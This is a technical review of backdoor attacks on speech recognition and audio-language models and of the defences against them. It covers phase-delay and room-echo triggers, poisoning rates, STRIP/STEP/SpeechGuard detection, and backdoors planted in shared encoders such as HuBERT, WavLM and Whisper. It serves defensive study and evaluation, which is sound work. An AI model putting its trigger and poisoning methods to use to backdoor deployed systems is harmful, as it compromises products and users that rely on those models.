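With the settings that Xiong and colleagues report, ten passes through the filter leave the strength of every frequency unchanged but delay sound at 4,000 Hz by about 12 milliseconds. The delay is about 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz and only 0.15 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz. Long delays occur only within a few hundred hertz of the filter's centre frequency, which explains why moving the centre by 500 Hz disabled the backdoor.

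The delay is about 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz and only 0.15 milliseconds at 1,000 Hz. Delays are long only within a few hundred hertz of the centre frequency, which explains why moving the centre by 500 Hz disabled the backdoor.

Xiong and colleagues attacked three speaker identification models, each trained to recognise 251 people from three-second clips. They applied the filter to 5% of the training clips and relabelled them as one target speaker. Across the three models and two datasets, LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, the attack success rate averaged 97.00% and never fell below 94%. The backdoored models' accuracy on unfiltered clips stayed within 1.54 percentage points of that of the clean models.

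Two of the models, ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector, work from spectral features, which normally drop the phase. Both models learned the trigger, so it must change those features. This is probably because the filter preserves the strength of each frequency over the whole clip, but not within each short window of a spectrogram. Windows commonly start 10 milliseconds apart, so a 12-millisecond delay moves the energy near 4 kHz about one window later. This would also explain why four passes, with a delay of about 5 milliseconds, mostly failed.

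### Did the trigger really survive the low-pass filter?

Xiong and colleagues applied four kinds of preprocessing to the LibriSpeech test clips. Two of them, phase jitter and random all-pass filtering, altered the phase and changed both benign accuracy and the attack success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The other two removed high frequencies. In the table, the share of clean clips misidentified is simply 100% minus benign accuracy:

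| Preprocessing | Model | Benign accuracy | Clean clips misidentified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ECAPA-TDNN | 98.89% | 1.11% | 99.70% |
| None | x-vector | 99.56% | 0.44% | 98.71% |
| None | RawNet3 | 99.33% | 0.67% | 94.89% |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | ECAPA-TDNN | 13.59% | 86.41% | 98.92% |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | x-vector | 13.39% | 86.61% | 96.82% |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | RawNet3 | 94.13% | 5.87% | 98.21% |
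| Resampling to 8 kHz | ECAPA-TDNN | 10.32% | 89.68% | 91.81% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | x-vector | 9.98% | 90.02% | 78.40% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | RawNet3 | 55.60% | 44.40% | 96.72% |

On ECAPA-TDNN, the filter left the attack success rate almost unchanged at 98.92%, but the filtered model also misidentified 86.41% of clean clips. The table does not show which speakers it chose for those clips. If it usually chose the target speaker, most of the 98.92% would reflect damage from the filter rather than the trigger.

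If the speakers started with equal numbers of clips, poisoning 5% of the training set gave the target speaker roughly 14 times as many as anyone else, and a model that receives an unfamiliar kind of recording may default to its most common label. Xiong and colleagues checked for this on unfiltered speech, where ECAPA-TDNN labeled only 0.20% of 1,000 clean clips from other speakers as the target. They report no such figure for filtered speech.

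RawNet3 provides much better evidence. After the low-pass filter, it misidentified only 5.87% of clean clips. Even if it misidentified all of those as the target, the trigger would still account for about 92 percentage points of the 98% attack success rate. For x-vector after resampling, the trigger may have had no effect, because the model misidentified 90.02% of clean clips and the attack success rate was only 78.40%.

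Resampling to 8 kHz reduced RawNet3's benign accuracy far more than the filter at 3.4 kHz did, even though resampling keeps frequencies up to 4 kHz and so should remove less. Perhaps the filter was gentle and left some sound above 3.4 kHz, including part of the region where the trigger is strongest. If so, the RawNet3 result shows that the trigger survives a gentle filter, but a sharper one might do more to disable it.

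The tests with noise and echo also lack this check. With music in the background at 5 dB, ECAPA-TDNN's benign accuracy was 28.7% and the attack success rate was 97.0%, which is hard to interpret. The milder tests are more informative. With other people talking in the background at 20 dB, benign accuracy was 88.2% and the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the trigger must have caused most of those successes.

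### What if the model had trained on filtered speech?

Xiong and colleagues trained their models on full 16 kHz recordings and filtered only the test clips. A company that identifies callers by telephone would train on telephone speech, which lacks high frequencies. Its model's benign accuracy should therefore be much higher than 13.59%, and the attack success rate would be easier to interpret.

The backdoor might be weaker in such a system. The poisoned clips would pass through the same filter in training and lose the region around 4 kHz. Only a delay of at most about 2 milliseconds would remain, close to the longest delay that two passes produce in full recordings. When Xiong and colleagues trained new models with only a few passes, the attack success rate was low.

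However, the attack worked across a broad range of centre frequencies when the frequency in training matched the one in use. A company therefore could not assume that telephone speech protects it from this type of trigger in general. The only way to find out would be to train and test a model on filtered speech and measure how often it also gives clean clips the target label.

### Undoing the delay

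A transformation can be easy to reverse if you know exactly what it did. Xiong and colleagues applied the opposite phase change to triggered clips, and ECAPA-TDNN then classified 0.10% of them as the target, about the same rate as for clean speech. This confirms that the model responds to the delays and not to some side effect of the processing.

A partial reversal can be enough, because cancelling six of the ten passes leaves exactly the effect of four, which was usually too weak to activate the backdoor. But the defender needs the right centre frequency, which an attacker would keep secret. The random all-pass filters presumably failed because they rarely cancelled the right delay. Xiong and colleagues did not report how the reversal affects benign accuracy, which matters because a defender would have to apply it to every recording.

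Xiong and colleagues tested the attack in a real room by playing 200 triggered clips per model from a smartphone and recording them with a computer a metre away. The attack weakened mainly on RawNet3, where the success rate fell from 96.00% to 78.00%. It fell from 100% to 96.50% on ECAPA-TDNN and rose from 98.50% to 99.00% on x-vector.

RawNet3 may have been affected more because it works from the waveform, where a room's echoes change the phase of every frequency. But the experiment included no clean clips played in the same room. In simulations, even a short echo cut ECAPA-TDNN's benign accuracy to 83.2%, and a longer one cut it to 55.3%. Some of ECAPA-TDNN's apparent resistance to the room could therefore come from the same confusion that the low-pass filter may have caused.

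### The echo of a room as a trigger

Echo usually hinders attackers by distorting the trigger on its way to the microphone. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes TrojanRoom, an attack that uses the echo of a particular room as the trigger. The attacker only has to speak in that room, so there is no loudspeaker to hide and no extra sound to notice.

The attacker estimates the echo from general information, such as the room's size and wall materials, without measuring it. Software generates many slightly different versions of that echo for the poisoned clips. The other training clips receive real echoes from other rooms, a routine form of augmentation, so the model has to learn the difference between rooms. Chen and colleagues poisoned only one class, such as the attacker's voice or one spoken command, so that the backdoor would not activate for everyone in the room.

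They tested six models in five rooms, playing recorded speech through a loudspeaker to stand in for a person. Average attack success rates ranged from 92.85% to 98.52% for spoken commands and from 97.41% to 100% for speaker recognition. Benign accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The attack was evidently less effective against some of the command models when the speech was live. With five volunteers speaking in person, 1.5 metres from the microphone, average success rates ranged from 43.39% to 95.05% for commands and from 85.71% to 100% for speaker recognition.

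Filtering had little effect on the trigger, because a room echoes all the frequencies of speech. Even when Chen and colleagues kept only the band from 500 to 3,000 Hz, the attack success rate stayed above 75% for commands and above 99% for speaker recognition. Lower sampling rates and coarser rounding weakened the attack, but they also reduced accuracy on clean audio.

Echo cancellation came closer to reversing the transformation. It adjusts a filter until the recording resembles a clean reference copy of the speech, and it sharply reduced the attack success rate. It also lowered accuracy on benign speech from across the room, but not on speech from close to the microphone. More importantly, the defence needs a clean reference copy, which a device does not have if its microphone picks up only speech already altered by the room.

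Changing the room was far more effective. Chen and colleagues measured the echoes of ten rooms, in five pairs with similar sizes and materials, and applied them to recordings by computer. They then tested each backdoored model with the echoes of all ten rooms:

| Echo used in the test | Attack success rate, spoken commands | Attack success rate, speaker recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Same room as in training | 89.0–97.5% | 93.3–100% |
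| The similar room | 36.7–68.8% | 41.7–91.7% |
| Other rooms | 2.2–42.5% | 0–41.7% |

A trigger for one meeting room might therefore work in an identical room next door, but it would be unreliable elsewhere in the building. The attacker's position also matters. Chen and colleagues tried 41 positions in one room, and the attack on spoken commands was weakest near the microphone, where the direct sound of the voice drowns out the echo and the success rate fell as low as 63.4%.

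Rearranging the room can also disable the backdoor. Moving the desks and chairs, or changing the whole layout, sharply reduced the attack success rate because the echo no longer matched the one in the poisoned clips. Adding or removing chairs made little difference, and people walking around weakened the attack only slightly.

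## Can a defender remove or detect a trigger that survives?

A trigger that survives routine processing still has to reach the model inside a recording, which gives a defender a chance to intercept it. The defender can try to strip out the trigger and keep the speech, or look for recordings that contain a trigger and refuse them. A voice activity detector does some stripping, but only in the pauses between words. Xin and Lv built SpeechGuard to detect triggers and then remove them while the model is in use. (They presented it at a conference in 2024, although the copy online dates from July 2026.)

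A defender can instead leave the recordings alone and repair the model. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes doing this by training the model further on clean recordings equal to 5% of the original training data. This requires access to the model's parameters, which a company that rents a speech service does not have. The trigger in the experiments was a white block painted onto the model's input features, not a sound, so the results are weak evidence about triggers that pass through a microphone.

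### Masking the trigger in a spectrogram

SpeechGuard removes a trigger by applying a mask that silences parts of the spectrogram. The ideal mask has a 1 in each time-frequency cell where the speech has more energy than the trigger, and a 0 in every other cell.

Multiplying the spectrogram by this mask keeps the cells where the speech is louder and silences the rest. The software then converts the result back into sound using the original recording's phases. If somebody whistles during the word "stop", the mask removes a narrow strip around the whistle's frequency and leaves most of the word.

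A defender receives only the mixture and can't measure X and N separately, so Xin and Lv trained a neural network to estimate the mask. They tested it on ten spoken commands and on a second dataset of spoken digits, with two types of model and three additive triggers. These were the results for the commands with a convolutional network:

| Trigger | Attack success rate before masking | Attack success rate after masking | Accuracy on triggered clips after masking | Accuracy on clean clips, before and after masking |
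|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.34% | 2.27% | 61.09% | 96.90%, 60.44% |
| Environmental sound | 98.76% | 4.11% | 86.98% | 96.98%, 86.39% |
| 6 kHz tone | 99.10% | 2.66% | 94.07% | 97.15%, 93.90% |

Masking reduced the attack success rate to below 10% in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and trigger, but the loss of accuracy varied a lot. Random noise covers the whole spectrogram, so the mask for it deletes a lot of speech. Accuracy on masked clips was almost the same whether or not they had contained the noise, so the remaining errors came from the mask, not from leftover trigger. The 6 kHz tone occupies a narrow band that the model doesn't need for recognition.

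Xin and Lv argue that an attack success rate below 10% is about the same as random guessing among ten labels. But a model that gets 90% of words right isn't guessing, so its ordinary errors are a better comparison. After masking, the model misclassified about 39% of the commands that had contained noise. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, each label would receive 4.3% of the clips, so an attack success rate of 2.27% is no evidence of a working trigger. With the spoken digits, the 6 kHz tone still succeeded 9.38% of the time against the convolutional network. That network misclassified only about 9% of clean digits after masking, or 1% for each wrong label. Either part of the trigger survived or the errors caused by the mask happened to favour the target label.

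Xin and Lv also tried a soft mask, which reduces each cell's energy according to how much of it comes from the trigger, much as an ordinary noise suppressor does. It preserved more of the speech but also more of the trigger, and accuracy was lower than with the all-or-nothing mask. They think the backdoored models responded to what remained of the trigger.

### What the mask needs, and what it misses

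To train the network, Xin and Lv used 100 triggered recordings that SpeechGuard's detection stage had caught. A real system would therefore have to catch about 100 attacks before it could clean up the next one. Training also requires the correct mask for each recording, which they computed by comparing the triggered clip with a corresponding clean one. They could do this easily because they had added the triggers themselves, but a defender who intercepts an attack has only the triggered version.

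A mask also leaves some of the trigger behind however well it is trained, because even the ideal mask keeps every cell in which the speech is louder than the trigger, along with the part of the trigger in that cell. If a trigger were as faint as the one Lan and colleagues used, the mask would remove it from the silent parts of a recording but leave much of it in the parts with speech.

Xin and Lv assume that attackers prefer frequencies away from speech, and their results are best where this is true. Their method doesn't apply to transformation triggers, because these add no separate sound N to compare with the speech.

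### Mixing a recording with other speech

An attacker wants a trigger to produce the target label whatever else is in the recording, and a defender can use this to detect it. If the defender makes the original word unrecognisable, a backdoored model's answer may stay the same.

Gao, Xu and colleagues first used this idea on images in *STRIP* (2019). In one example, they blended a handwritten 8 with several other digits, and the model's prediction changed between blends. When the 8 carried a trigger, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

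Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, extended the method to text and sound. For each incoming recording, the software makes N copies, adds a different clean recording to each and computes the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here y with subscripts n and i is the probability the model gives label i for mixture n, and M is the number of labels. With ten labels, H is zero if the model gives a single label all the probability for every mixture, and about 3.3 if it gives all ten labels equal probability every time. The software flags a recording if H is below a threshold that the defender sets using only clean recordings.

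This formula measures the model's confidence in its label for each mixture, not whether its labels agree across mixtures. If the model labels one mixture "three" and the next "nine", both with high confidence, the recording still gets a low score. This probably causes some false alarms.

In the audio experiments, the task was to recognise ten spoken digits and the trigger was a burst of random noise. The software made 100 mixtures per recording. With the threshold set to reject 3% of clean clips, it missed 5.30% of triggered clips when tested on a one-dimensional convolutional network, or 3.55% excluding clips whose trigger had failed to activate the backdoor. Gao and colleagues also found that more successful triggers tended to be easier to detect, which follows from how the method works.

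SpeechGuard's detection stage is a version of STRIP that controls the volume of the added sound. Simple addition can drown out a quiet clip and barely affect a loud one. Xin and Lv instead scale the added sound p by a factor α that depends on the recording x and the chosen signal-to-noise ratio q:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\sum_t p(t)^2}}$$

They chose 10 dB, which gives the added sound a tenth of the recording's power. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of clean commands, the method missed at most 1.5% of triggered clips with the convolutional network. With a recurrent network, it missed 2.9% of clips with random noise, 9.95% with the 6 kHz tone and 16.1% with the environmental sound.

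### How STEP tests a recording

STRIP depends on a trigger that can overpower other speech. A room's echo may not do that, because the speech that the defender mixes in brings its own acoustics. STEP, which Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, adds a test with milder distortions. It needs only the model's final label, while STRIP needs the probabilities behind it. The software goes through five steps:

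1. It runs the model on the recording and notes the label.
2. It makes 11 distorted copies that should not change the meaning, using added noise, room echo, echo reduction, resampling, low-pass filtering and changes of speed. For each copy it records a 1 if the label changes and a 0 if it doesn't.
3. It mixes the recording with randomly chosen clean speech at three levels, five times per level. For each level it calculates the share of the mixtures that change the label.
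4. Two anomaly detectors compare these results with those for clean recordings. One scores the 11 distortions and the other scores the three mixing levels.
5. It combines the two scores and flags the recording if the total exceeds a threshold.

Each mixture has the form αx + (1 − α)z, where x is the recording, z is the other speech and α is the recording's share. The defender trains the detectors only on clean recordings, so they need no example of the trigger or knowledge of the attack.

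The combined score gives more weight to the detector whose scores vary less on clean speech. If P stands for the distortions and B for the mixtures, the weight of the mixture score is:

$$\beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_P^2 + 1/\sigma_B^2}$$

where σ² is the variance of a score on clean recordings. If the variance is 0.04 for the distortions and 0.01 for the mixtures, for example, β is 100 / (25 + 100), or 0.8. The whole procedure adds 26 runs of the model for every recording, though a computer can process them together as one batch.

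### How well does STEP work?

Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks on an x-vector speaker recognition model, using the LibriSpeech dataset, and compared STEP with four earlier detectors. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered recording gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of clean recordings flagged equals the share of triggered recordings missed.

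| Trigger | STRIP, AUROC | TeCo, AUROC | STEP, AUROC | STEP, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine tone | 99.97% | 8.82% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Environmental sound | 100.00% | 10.34% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| Tone labelled "ultrasonic" | 99.97% | 85.36% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | 91.61% | 16.40% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| Stylistic effects | 88.42% | 21.04% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
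| Emotional tone | 76.56% | 13.02% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| Room echo | 76.23% | 4.77% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Average | 90.39% | 22.82% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

STRIP already detects the three added sounds almost perfectly. STEP outperforms it on the last four attacks, mainly because of the mild distortions. The distortions alone gave an AUROC of 94.37% for the emotional trigger and 94.04% for the room echo, compared with 56.61% and 58.13% for the mixtures alone. For the sine tone, the mixtures did better, with 99.84% against 89.52%.

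The comparison somewhat favours STEP, because Wang and colleagues ran STRIP with ten mixtures per recording, while Gao and colleagues had used 100. Wang and colleagues also poisoned 20% of the training data, four times the 5% used in many of the attacks described earlier. If stronger backdoors are easier to detect, both methods may do worse against an attacker who poisons less data.

Two of the other detectors did no better than chance. One of them, *SCALE-UP* (2023), was designed for images and checks whether a prediction stays the same when it scales the input values. Scaling a sound changes its volume, which has no effect if the model first normalises the level of every recording. Wang and colleagues confirmed this explanation with a speaker verification system without this normalisation, where SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 98%.

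The other, NEO, replaces random 100-millisecond segments with noise to see whether the label changes. Wang and colleagues point out that this can't remove a trigger that runs through the whole recording, as the three transformation triggers do. NEO also failed on the sine tone, perhaps because the tone lasted much longer than a segment.

STEP's performance largely carried over to other models and tasks. Only the examples of clean behaviour changed:

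| Model and task | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| x-vector, speaker recognition | 97.92% | 4.54% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, speaker recognition | 98.32% | 3.59% |
| x-vector, spoken commands | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| Convolutional network, spoken commands | 92.6% | 10.6% |
| Recurrent network, spoken commands | 91.5% | 11.7% |

The last two models are small networks like those a phone might run constantly to listen for commands, and on them the error rate more than doubled. On the speaker verification system, STEP had an AUROC of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%, but that test used only one trigger, a steady tone.

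Wang and colleagues also played recordings triggered by the sine tone, the environmental sound or the room echo through a loudspeaker in a meeting room, and recorded them on three phones. They did this for both speaker recognition and spoken commands. The backdoor activated in 175 of the 180 recordings, and STEP flagged all 175. However, every recording contained a trigger, so a detector that flagged anything played through a loudspeaker would have done equally well. To rule this out, the experiment needed clean speech recorded in the same way.

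### Are triggers fragile or stable?

TeCo's results seem to conflict with the reasoning behind STEP. According to Wang and colleagues, mild distortions expose triggers because triggers are fragile. Yet TeCo usually rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. Wang and colleagues explain that TeCo's distortions disturbed clean speech more than the triggers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed TeCo for images in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They found that clean images tended to fail at similar severity levels under many kinds of distortion, while images with triggers withstood some kinds and failed quickly under others. TeCo therefore increases each distortion from level 1 to level 5 and records the level at which the label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of those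 levels, and a high score marks an image as suspicious.

Wang and colleagues describe TeCo as a search for inputs that are unusually stable, but the score responds to unevenness. These invented recordings, each with five distortions, show the difference:

| Recording | Levels at which the label changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2, 6, 3, 6, 5 | 1.6 |
| Trigger that withstands every distortion | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
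| Trigger that fails immediately under every distortion | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Trigger that withstands some and fails under others | 1, 6, 1, 6, 6 | 2.4 |

TeCo was built for the case in the last row of the table. A very stable trigger and a very fragile one both score zero, which is lower than clean speech, so either could produce the backwards results. TeCo's scores therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that triggers are fragile.

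STEP's design suggests that the triggers were often more stable than the clean speech. Its detector for the 11 distortions is linear, so it gives each distortion a weight and adds the weights of those that changed the label. A standard linear one-class detector, trained on lists of zeros and ones like those Wang and colleagues describe, can't learn negative weights, and it flags unusually low totals. Unless the experimenters rescaled the lists or reversed the score, it would flag recordings whose labels changed less often than normal and accept those whose labels changed more often, so this part of STEP would have succeeded because the triggers were stable. Checking this would require the share of labels that each distortion changed, reported separately for clean and triggered speech.

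Earlier results also show that stability depends on the distortion. In two of the models that Xiong and colleagues tested, a low-pass filter ruined ordinary speaker recognition, but most triggered clips still got the target label. Chen and colleagues' room trigger often failed when another room's echo replaced the original one. But STEP adds an echo on top of the original instead of replacing it, so the trigger may survive.

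A detector can work whether triggers are more or less stable than clean speech, as long as triggered and clean recordings respond differently to mild distortions. Removal is harder, because if triggers are more stable, the same distortions would damage the speech before they disabled the backdoor.

### One trigger in 10,000 recordings

An AUROC of almost 98% doesn't mean that most alarms are real. Suppose a system receives 10,000 recordings, one of which contains a trigger. At STEP's average equal error rate, the detector flags 4.54% of the 9,999 clean recordings:

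$$9{,}999 \times 0.0454 \approx 454$$

The detector has about a 95% chance of catching the single trigger. If it does, that alarm is one of roughly 455, and the rest are false alarms on ordinary speech.

The average also hides differences between attacks. For raised pitch with a hidden tone, the equal error rate is 8.47%, which would mean about 847 false alarms. Each equal error rate uses a threshold specific to that attack, but a defender doesn't know the attack in advance and has to choose one threshold for all attacks.

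A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more triggers. To get only ten false alarms in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%, and the AUROC and equal error rate don't determine how many triggers STEP would catch at that level. In SpeechGuard's results for the environmental sound and the recurrent network, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% raised the share of missed triggers from 6.5% to 16.1%.

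The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with the flagged recording. Locking 454 customers out of their bank accounts would be unacceptable, but SpeechGuard masks suspicious recordings and still tries to recognise the words. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 500 of 10,000 clean commands for masking. The mask for the environmental sound lowers accuracy by 10.59 percentage points, so masking those 500 would cause about 53 extra errors, while masking all 10,000 would cause about 1,059. Even an imperfect detector can therefore limit the accuracy lost to purification.

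*Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for triggers in the recordings people provide when they enrol in a voice authentication system. It concentrates on one type of trigger, raised pitch with an added high-pitched signal. The software measures each recording's average pitch, its energy at high frequencies and how much each of these varies, then combines the measurements into one score. It judges each account from ten three-second recordings. A neural network also checks accounts for triggers and for a separate kind of attack, in which somebody else's voice replaces part of the user's data.

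With the defence, the attack success rate was 4.17% on LibriSpeech, 11.11% on VoxCeleb and 15.22% on the two combined. Mohammadi and colleagues compare these rates with 95–100% without a defence, but they take that figure from Cai and colleagues, who attacked the recognition of short commands. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain. A search for high pitch and high-frequency energy offers no obvious protection against other triggers, such as slower speech or a room's echo.

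Between 71% and 81% of the accounts that the neural network labelled as triggered really were. That share is high partly because the experimenters had put triggers in 5% of all accounts. On LibriSpeech, which had about 111 triggered accounts, the pitch and frequency check wrongly flagged 30 of about 2,100 legitimate accounts and set aside 112 others for manual review. If only two accounts had been triggered, the same check would have flagged at most 32, 30 of them legitimate. Since the score rises with average pitch, people with high voices might be flagged more often.

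### What should a fair test report?

A low attack success rate can mean either that a defence removed the trigger or that it ruined the model's accuracy on clean inputs. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, mostly for images. The attack success rate was reported for about 65% of the defences from AI conferences and 80% of those from security conferences, but accuracy on clean inputs was reported for only 48% and 39%. In the team's own tests, some defences stopped the hardest attack only by reducing clean accuracy to below 10%.

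A test of preprocessing should therefore report both accuracy on clean speech after processing and how often the model recognises triggered speech correctly. Xin and Lv report both, so their results show the damage that the mask for random noise does. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that preprocessing can harm ordinary recognition as well as triggers, and their low-pass test is an example.

Some of that harm may arise only because the model trained on unprocessed speech. To find out, researchers should process all of the same poisoned data, train a second model on it, and test that model on processed speech. This also shows whether a model can still learn the backdoor after processing.

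The test also needs to count how often clean, processed speech from other classes gets the target label. If h is the preprocessing and G adds the trigger, the effect of the trigger is:

$$\Delta = P\big(f(h(G(x))) = y^*\big) - P\big(f(h(x)) = y^*\big)$$

Suppose that 95% of triggered clips get the target label after filtering. If 1% of filtered clean clips also get that label, the trigger accounts for 94 percentage points. If 90% of them do, the trigger accounts for only 5 points, and the filter is causing the model to give almost every clip the target label.

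Detectors need a similar control. Researchers should choose the threshold using clean recordings, keep it fixed for every attack, and count false alarms on clean speech from the same rooms and devices as the triggered speech. Abad and colleagues also recommend testing each defence on models without a backdoor, since most owners who install a defence will have a clean model. Most of the papers they reviewed do not discuss that case, and few report running time, which can decide whether a defence is practical. The pitch and frequency check of Mohammadi and colleagues takes four to six seconds per account, which is tolerable at enrolment but would be slow before every spoken command.

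Finally, a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Abad and colleagues found that such an attacker had been considered for about 58% of the defences they reviewed. Gao and colleagues tested the image version of STRIP against an attempt to manipulate its entropy score and report that it remained effective. Wang and colleagues leave this test for future work, but argue that evading STEP would be difficult because a trigger that withstands distortion has to run through the whole signal. It would then dominate mixtures with other speech, which would reveal it.

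Their own results weaken that argument. The emotional tone and the room echo run through the whole recording, yet the detector that used only mixtures was barely better than chance at finding them. The distortion test did detect those triggers, but nobody had designed them to evade it. Attackers can prepare for a known operation, as Roh and colleagues did when they optimised altered recordings to withstand a codec. Krčo and colleagues found that voice anonymisation, which changes how a speaker sounds, made their voice-triggered backdoor activate less often, but an attacker who had planned for anonymisation could get around it.

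## Do these findings hold for large pretrained speech and audio-language models?

Most of the results so far come from small networks that choose one label for a short recording. Many products now use a much larger model that another organisation has already trained on a huge variety of audio. The Speech Commands dataset contains about 29 hours of audio, while the Qwen Team reports in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) that its model's audio encoder, which turns sound into a form the rest of the model can use, was trained on 40 million hours.

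A large pretrained model has been trained on many sirens and whistles that had no effect on the correct output, so it might be harder to train it to treat one of them as a trigger. It also generates free text, so a backdoor may have to control a whole sequence of words. Companies often fine-tune these models before deploying them, which could erase a backdoor.

The effect of resampling doesn't depend on the model's size. Qwen3.5-Omni converts every recording to 16 kHz and then to a mel spectrogram, much as a small command classifier does, so the usual anti-aliasing filter removes a 21 kHz tone in both cases. The open questions are about triggers that survive this preprocessing.

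### Does a noise-resistant model ignore background sounds?

Varied training helps a model transcribe noisy speech, but the model may still retain information about the noise that a backdoor could respond to. Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Whisper-AT*, found such information in Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech. They left the model unchanged, gave it recordings of 50 kinds of everyday sound, and trained a simple classifier to name each sound from Whisper's internal activity. The classifier was right 87.0% of the time even when it used only the encoder's last layer.

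The other speech models in the comparison lost more of this information in their deeper layers, and noise degraded their transcripts more. Whisper also tended to be most robust to the kinds of noise that the classifier could identify. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper first encodes the type of noise and then uses that information to transcribe the speech.

The model may therefore still represent a siren internally even when the siren has no effect on the transcript, and fine-tuning can then teach the model to respond to it. The finger snaps and car horns that activated backdoors in Whisper fit this explanation.

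Developers also reuse encoders. According to *Whisper-AuT* (2026), audio-language models typically use Whisper's encoder. The model in *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses an encoder that another team developed from Whisper, and its developers froze that encoder while training the rest of the model. Nothing suggests that any of these encoders has a backdoor. But if one did, the backdoor could spread to many products, and developers who froze the encoder could not train the backdoor out of it.

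### One altered model, nine tasks

Yun and colleagues studied this risk with HuBERT and WavLM, two speech foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other developers adapt. They assumed an attacker who downloads a model's published parameters, alters them and uploads the result. The attacker has no access to the original training data and doesn't know what later developers will use the model for. Once a product built on the model is in use, the attacker can only play a sound near its microphone.

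Without knowing the later task, the attacker can't choose a target label. Instead, the altered model produces nearly the same internal representation for every recording that contains the trigger, which hides what was different about each one from the later stages. These are some of the results for HuBERT with a siren at 10 dB:

| Task and measure | Clean model, with siren | Backdoored model, no siren | Backdoored model, with siren |
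|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Spoken commands, accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Speaker's intent, accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Emotion, accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |

The first column of figures is a control, showing that the siren alone does little harm. On ordinary recordings, the backdoor most clearly hurt speaker identification, where accuracy fell from 81.9% to 76.9%. Results for WavLM were similar, and a bark, a flute and an oboe ruined HuBERT's transcripts about as thoroughly as the siren did.

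Yun and colleagues say that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, but eight of the nine tasks test this only weakly. The standard recipes for those eight train a small network on top of the foundation model and leave that model's parameters unchanged, so the training could not have erased the backdoor. Transcription is a better test because HuBERT's usual recipe adjusts most of the model's parameters. In that test, the backdoor survived 25,000 training updates on ten hours of transcribed speech.

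Longer fine-tuning did weaken the backdoor. After 80,000 larger updates on at least 80 hours of speech, the word error rate with the siren was below 20%. That took about 13 times as much training as the standard recipe. Using twice as much speech to plant the backdoor restored some of its strength after fine-tuning on up to 60 hours of speech, but not after fine-tuning on more.

Pruning, which removes parts of the network, was less successful. Removing 60% cut the word error rate with the siren to 37.3%, but raised it from 11.4% to 23.4% on clean speech.

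### The same weakening has different effects on different tasks

The earlier tests of a quieter siren measured only transcription. When the siren was 10 dB quieter than in training, the model got nearly half of the words right. Speaker identification hardly recovered, with accuracy rising from 0.7% to 6.2%, compared with 76.9% without the siren. Accuracy rose from 6.6% to 18.0% on intent and from 28.0% to 47.4% on spoken commands.

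Preprocessing that turned down the siren by 10 dB relative to the speech would therefore make some transcripts partly readable but leave speaker identification almost useless. When tasks share a model, a defence tested on one may not protect another.

The beep-then-bark trigger creates a different problem for testing, because neither sound had much effect alone, nor did the two together in the wrong order. Yun and colleagues designed it to avoid accidental activation. An owner who played common noises to the model one at a time would miss this backdoor, and testing every ordered pair of different sounds from a library of 50 would take 2,450 combinations.

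The study tested playback in a room and the deletion of input frames, but no other preprocessing such as a codec, a low-pass filter, resampling or a noise suppressor.

### How a backdoor passes through a speech-language pipeline

Many audio-language models consist of an encoder, a language model and a small connector that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. To find out which of these parts carries a backdoor, Fortier and colleagues built a pipeline from the WavLM encoder, a three-layer connector and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and used the typewriter click as the trigger.

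They first trained the whole pipeline on poisoned data, which gave the 99.2% success rate mentioned earlier for transcripts. With other encoders, the rate was 90.76% for HuBERT, 93.85% for wav2vec 2.0 and 93.40% for Whisper, so Whisper's more varied training evidently gave it no special protection.

Fortier and colleagues next exposed only some parts of the pipeline to poisoned data. The encoder mattered most, although the pipeline could sometimes learn the backdoor when the encoder stayed clean. The language model could not learn it alone. But they trained only small add-on layers in the language model and kept its original parameters fixed, so a fully trained one might behave differently.

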